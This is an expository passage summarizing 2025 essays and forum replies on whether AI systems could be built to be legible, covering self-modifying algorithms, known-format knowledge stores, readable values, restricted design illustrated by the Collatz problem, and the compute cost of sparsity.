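Wyeth (2025), in *Glass box learners want to be black box*, asks whether researchers could avoid opacity by writing an elegant algorithm for intelligence. He suspects that a fairly short one exists, but that it would learn and modify itself until it looked like noise. He cites Legg's theorem and the fact that data look random once they have been compressed as far as possible. He also cites transformers, whose simple training algorithm produces complicated results, and Manuel Blum's speedup theorem, under which every program for certain problems can be replaced by a much faster one. A commenter pointed out that the faster programs in Blum's proof rely on built-in tables of answers that no general method could compute, which makes them a poor model of learning. Wyeth describes his case as intuitive speculation.

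In an essay the same year, Byrnes reached a similar conclusion without the mathematics. If programmers can't write down facts like the usual colour of tires, their code has to define a learning algorithm that discovers them. That algorithm may be simple and legible, but so was the one that produced GPT-3, and Yudkowsky counts GPT-3 as inscrutable. Byrnes was therefore unsure what more readable alternative Yudkowsky had in mind.

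One reply suggested that researchers might have hoped for a learning algorithm that stores its knowledge in a known format. It could learn a billion concepts that nobody had time to read, but people would still know what a concept looks like in the system, what it does and how it combines with others. Another commenter described a design in which one module forms beliefs, another updates them by a known rule and a third chooses actions, so that researchers could prove things about the whole without reading every belief. Engineers have the same advantage when they run a known inference algorithm on a large Bayes net with unnamed nodes. This advantage remains as the model grows, although the hardness results show that knowing the algorithm may not be enough to predict its answers.

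In other replies, commenters asked for less readability. One proposed separating a system's model of the world from its values. People could then accept an unreadable world model, which any system smarter than them would have anyway, as long as they could read the values. Another compared AI to secure software, which engineers get by restricting how they write it from the start rather than writing it freely and trying to prove it safe afterwards. This commenter used the Collatz conjecture to show that simple instructions can be hard to prove things about. The procedure starts with a positive whole number, halves it if it is even, otherwise triples it and adds one, and repeats. Anyone can understand these steps, but nobody has proved that every starting number eventually leads to 1. The commenter concluded that people should build AI using methods that never produce such puzzles.

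Restrictions like these may require much more computation or make the system less capable. *Insofar as you've missed reality's ontology*, another forum contribution, argues that pushing a learning system gently towards sparsity or readable programs leaves it nearly as messy as before, while pushing hard cripples it. It estimates that useful levels of sparsity require 100 to 1,000 times more training computation, and considers the search for symbolic programs even less practical, but it allows that careful tuning might find a useful compromise. The code that language models now write for games is a partial exception to the claim about programs, because the language model does the searching and its own weights don't have to be readable.
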